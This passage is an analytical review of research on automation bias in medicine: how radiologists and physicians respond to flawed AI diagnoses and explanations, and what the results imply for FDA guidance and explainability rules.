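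*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times.

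The false findings clearly influenced the inexperienced readers. But each percentage comes from only 30 ratings by about three people, so the apparent resistance of the very experienced readers could easily be luck. The result also concerns false alarms, and in the mammography study too, the clearest benefit of experience was resisting suggestions that an image was more suspicious than it was. A radiologist who can tell that a reported bulge is harmless may still overlook a real one that the AI didn't report.

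### Do explanations help clinicians resist a bad model?

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians used symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to judge whether each of nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without help, six with an AI's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. They were right 73% of the time without help.

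According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), predictions and explanations from a standard model raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations based on the X-ray image did not offset the harm.

This result is a serious problem for any rule that relies on explanations, because the clinicians could see part of the basis for a bad prediction and still followed it. The explanations may have been the wrong kind. An image explanation can show which part of an X-ray influenced the model, but a doctor still has to work out whether that part should have influenced it. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour as saying that researchers still have a lot of work to do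 on explanations that clinicians can understand. A systematic bias is also hard to recognise in a single patient, as in the experiments on mental health emergencies.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors made repeated attempts to diagnose rare blood diseases with help from a language model. When the model's response was biased, their second answers were often the same as their first or worse. Seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't reduce this effect, even though written reasoning might be easier to check. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise. The odds ratio for the second attempt was 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. The researchers also grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, so doctors who kept a correct diagnosis after seeing bad advice were counted with those whose answers got worse.

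### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to diagnose each case in their own words. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

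| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges show how often radiologists followed the output when the explanation was right and when it was wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

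Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the ranked list fits that conclusion, but the comparison with a diagnosis alone does not, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only a diagnosis. The reasoning group did better than the diagnosis-only group partly because it followed more of the right advice. It also received better advice, since GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. That alone could explain up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gap in accuracy between the two groups.

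The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the advice. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. These cases may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with faulty reasoning, the radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the disease on the scan and paid little attention to the text. That would be a sensible use of expertise, but it suggests that they weren't judging the diagnosis by GPT-4's reasoning.

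The ranked list helped doctors least. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. The evidence is limited, because the first item was wrong in only seven cases and the formats were not all wrong about the same patients. Still, the result raises doubts about the FDA's guidance, which treats a prioritised list of options as a typical way of supporting a doctor's judgement without directing it.

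In two of the three formats, trained readers followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses, a much smaller share than people did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a radiologist who can recognise a disease can check the AI in a way that most laypeople can't.

### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can avoid being misled by its errors. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. The researchers gave half the physicians error-free recommendations and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

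Physicians who received error-free recommendations from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The group that received flawed recommendations also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%). Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did.

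The training therefore didn't fully protect the doctors from automation bias. It may have helped, but they had all received it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Lack of time can make automation bias worse, as the FDA says, but these doctors made mistakes without an emergency, and they had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes per case.

Half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. If all the harm came from those three cases, and doctors behaved the same way with a system that was wrong in one case out of 20, the average loss would be about 1.4 points instead of 14. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have done without any.

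*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a way to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged across three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

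A traffic light can show a doctor which recommendations to doubt, unlike a general description of the software. But if she rejects a diagnosis because the light is red, she may have deferred to three other AIs without reviewing the basis for the diagnosis herself. Patients benefit either way as long as the lights are accurate. If all the models make the same error, a green light could make her less likely to find it.

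### Good advice that doctors didn't use

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Even if the 2-point difference was real, it was only about an eighth of what the physicians could have gained by copying the model's answers.

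This seems to conflict with the 2025 trial in Pakistan, where doctors readily adopted ChatGPT's recommendations. That may be because they received ready-made recommendations, while physicians in the 2024 trial had access to the model and may have asked it narrower questions or never asked for a diagnosis. If so, they didn't reject good advice so much as fail to get it.

The professional forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues did reject good advice, so expertise doesn't always help people recognise when an algorithm knows better.

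### Judges, auditors and analysts

Professionals outside medicine also make these mistakes, as the pilots and tutors described earlier did. But judges, auditors and financial analysts may not respond to AI as doctors do, because they have different opportunities to check its advice.

An auditor who receives a warning about a suspicious payment can check it against the invoice. A judge who receives an estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend has nothing comparable to check it against, and if she keeps the defendant in custody, she never learns whether the estimate was right. A financial analyst does learn whether a forecast was right, but may have to wait a year, and luck affects the result. On the cost-benefit account, explanations should therefore help the auditor most. The judge should also learn less from experience than a radiologist who can compare her diagnoses with later biopsies.

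### Do these results contradict the rules?

Much of the clinical evidence concerns AI that reads medical images, such as mammograms or chest X-rays. The FDA regulates this software however well it explains its output, because the first criterion excludes image analysis from the exemption. The trials with written cases are closer to what the exemption covers. But no experiment seems to have tested the fourth criterion in full by giving doctors everything the guidance recommends. That includes a plain-language account of how the developers tested the software, on which patients, and what information about the current patient was missing.

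The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that access to reasons is enough. Image explanations didn't offset a biased model, and step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists reject more wrong diagnoses than they did with a diagnosis alone. The trial in Pakistan poses a similar problem for Article 14, since training in critical evaluation didn't prevent the harm from wrong recommendations. Awareness and access to reasons may still be necessary, because a doctor who can't see why the software recommends a drug is unlikely to notice that it didn't account for an allergy.

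Requiring reasons can also reduce accuracy if the most accurate systems are the hardest to explain. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose between systems as if they were deploying them. Participants favoured accuracy over transparency more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Suppose a hospital can buy a system that explains its recommendations and is right 80% of the time, or an opaque one that is right 90% of the time. Even if doctors correct a third of the first system's errors and never reject its right advice, they will be right only 87% of the time. The opaque system would be the better choice, unless the hospital's patients differ from those the developers tested it on and doctors need to see its reasons to notice the difference.

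The FDA suggests that some developers test their designs with users, which could address part of the problem, depending on what the developers measure. If asked, most doctors might truthfully say they understand an explanation, but their answers wouldn't show whether they rely primarily on the software. To find that out, a developer would have to include some wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors reject.
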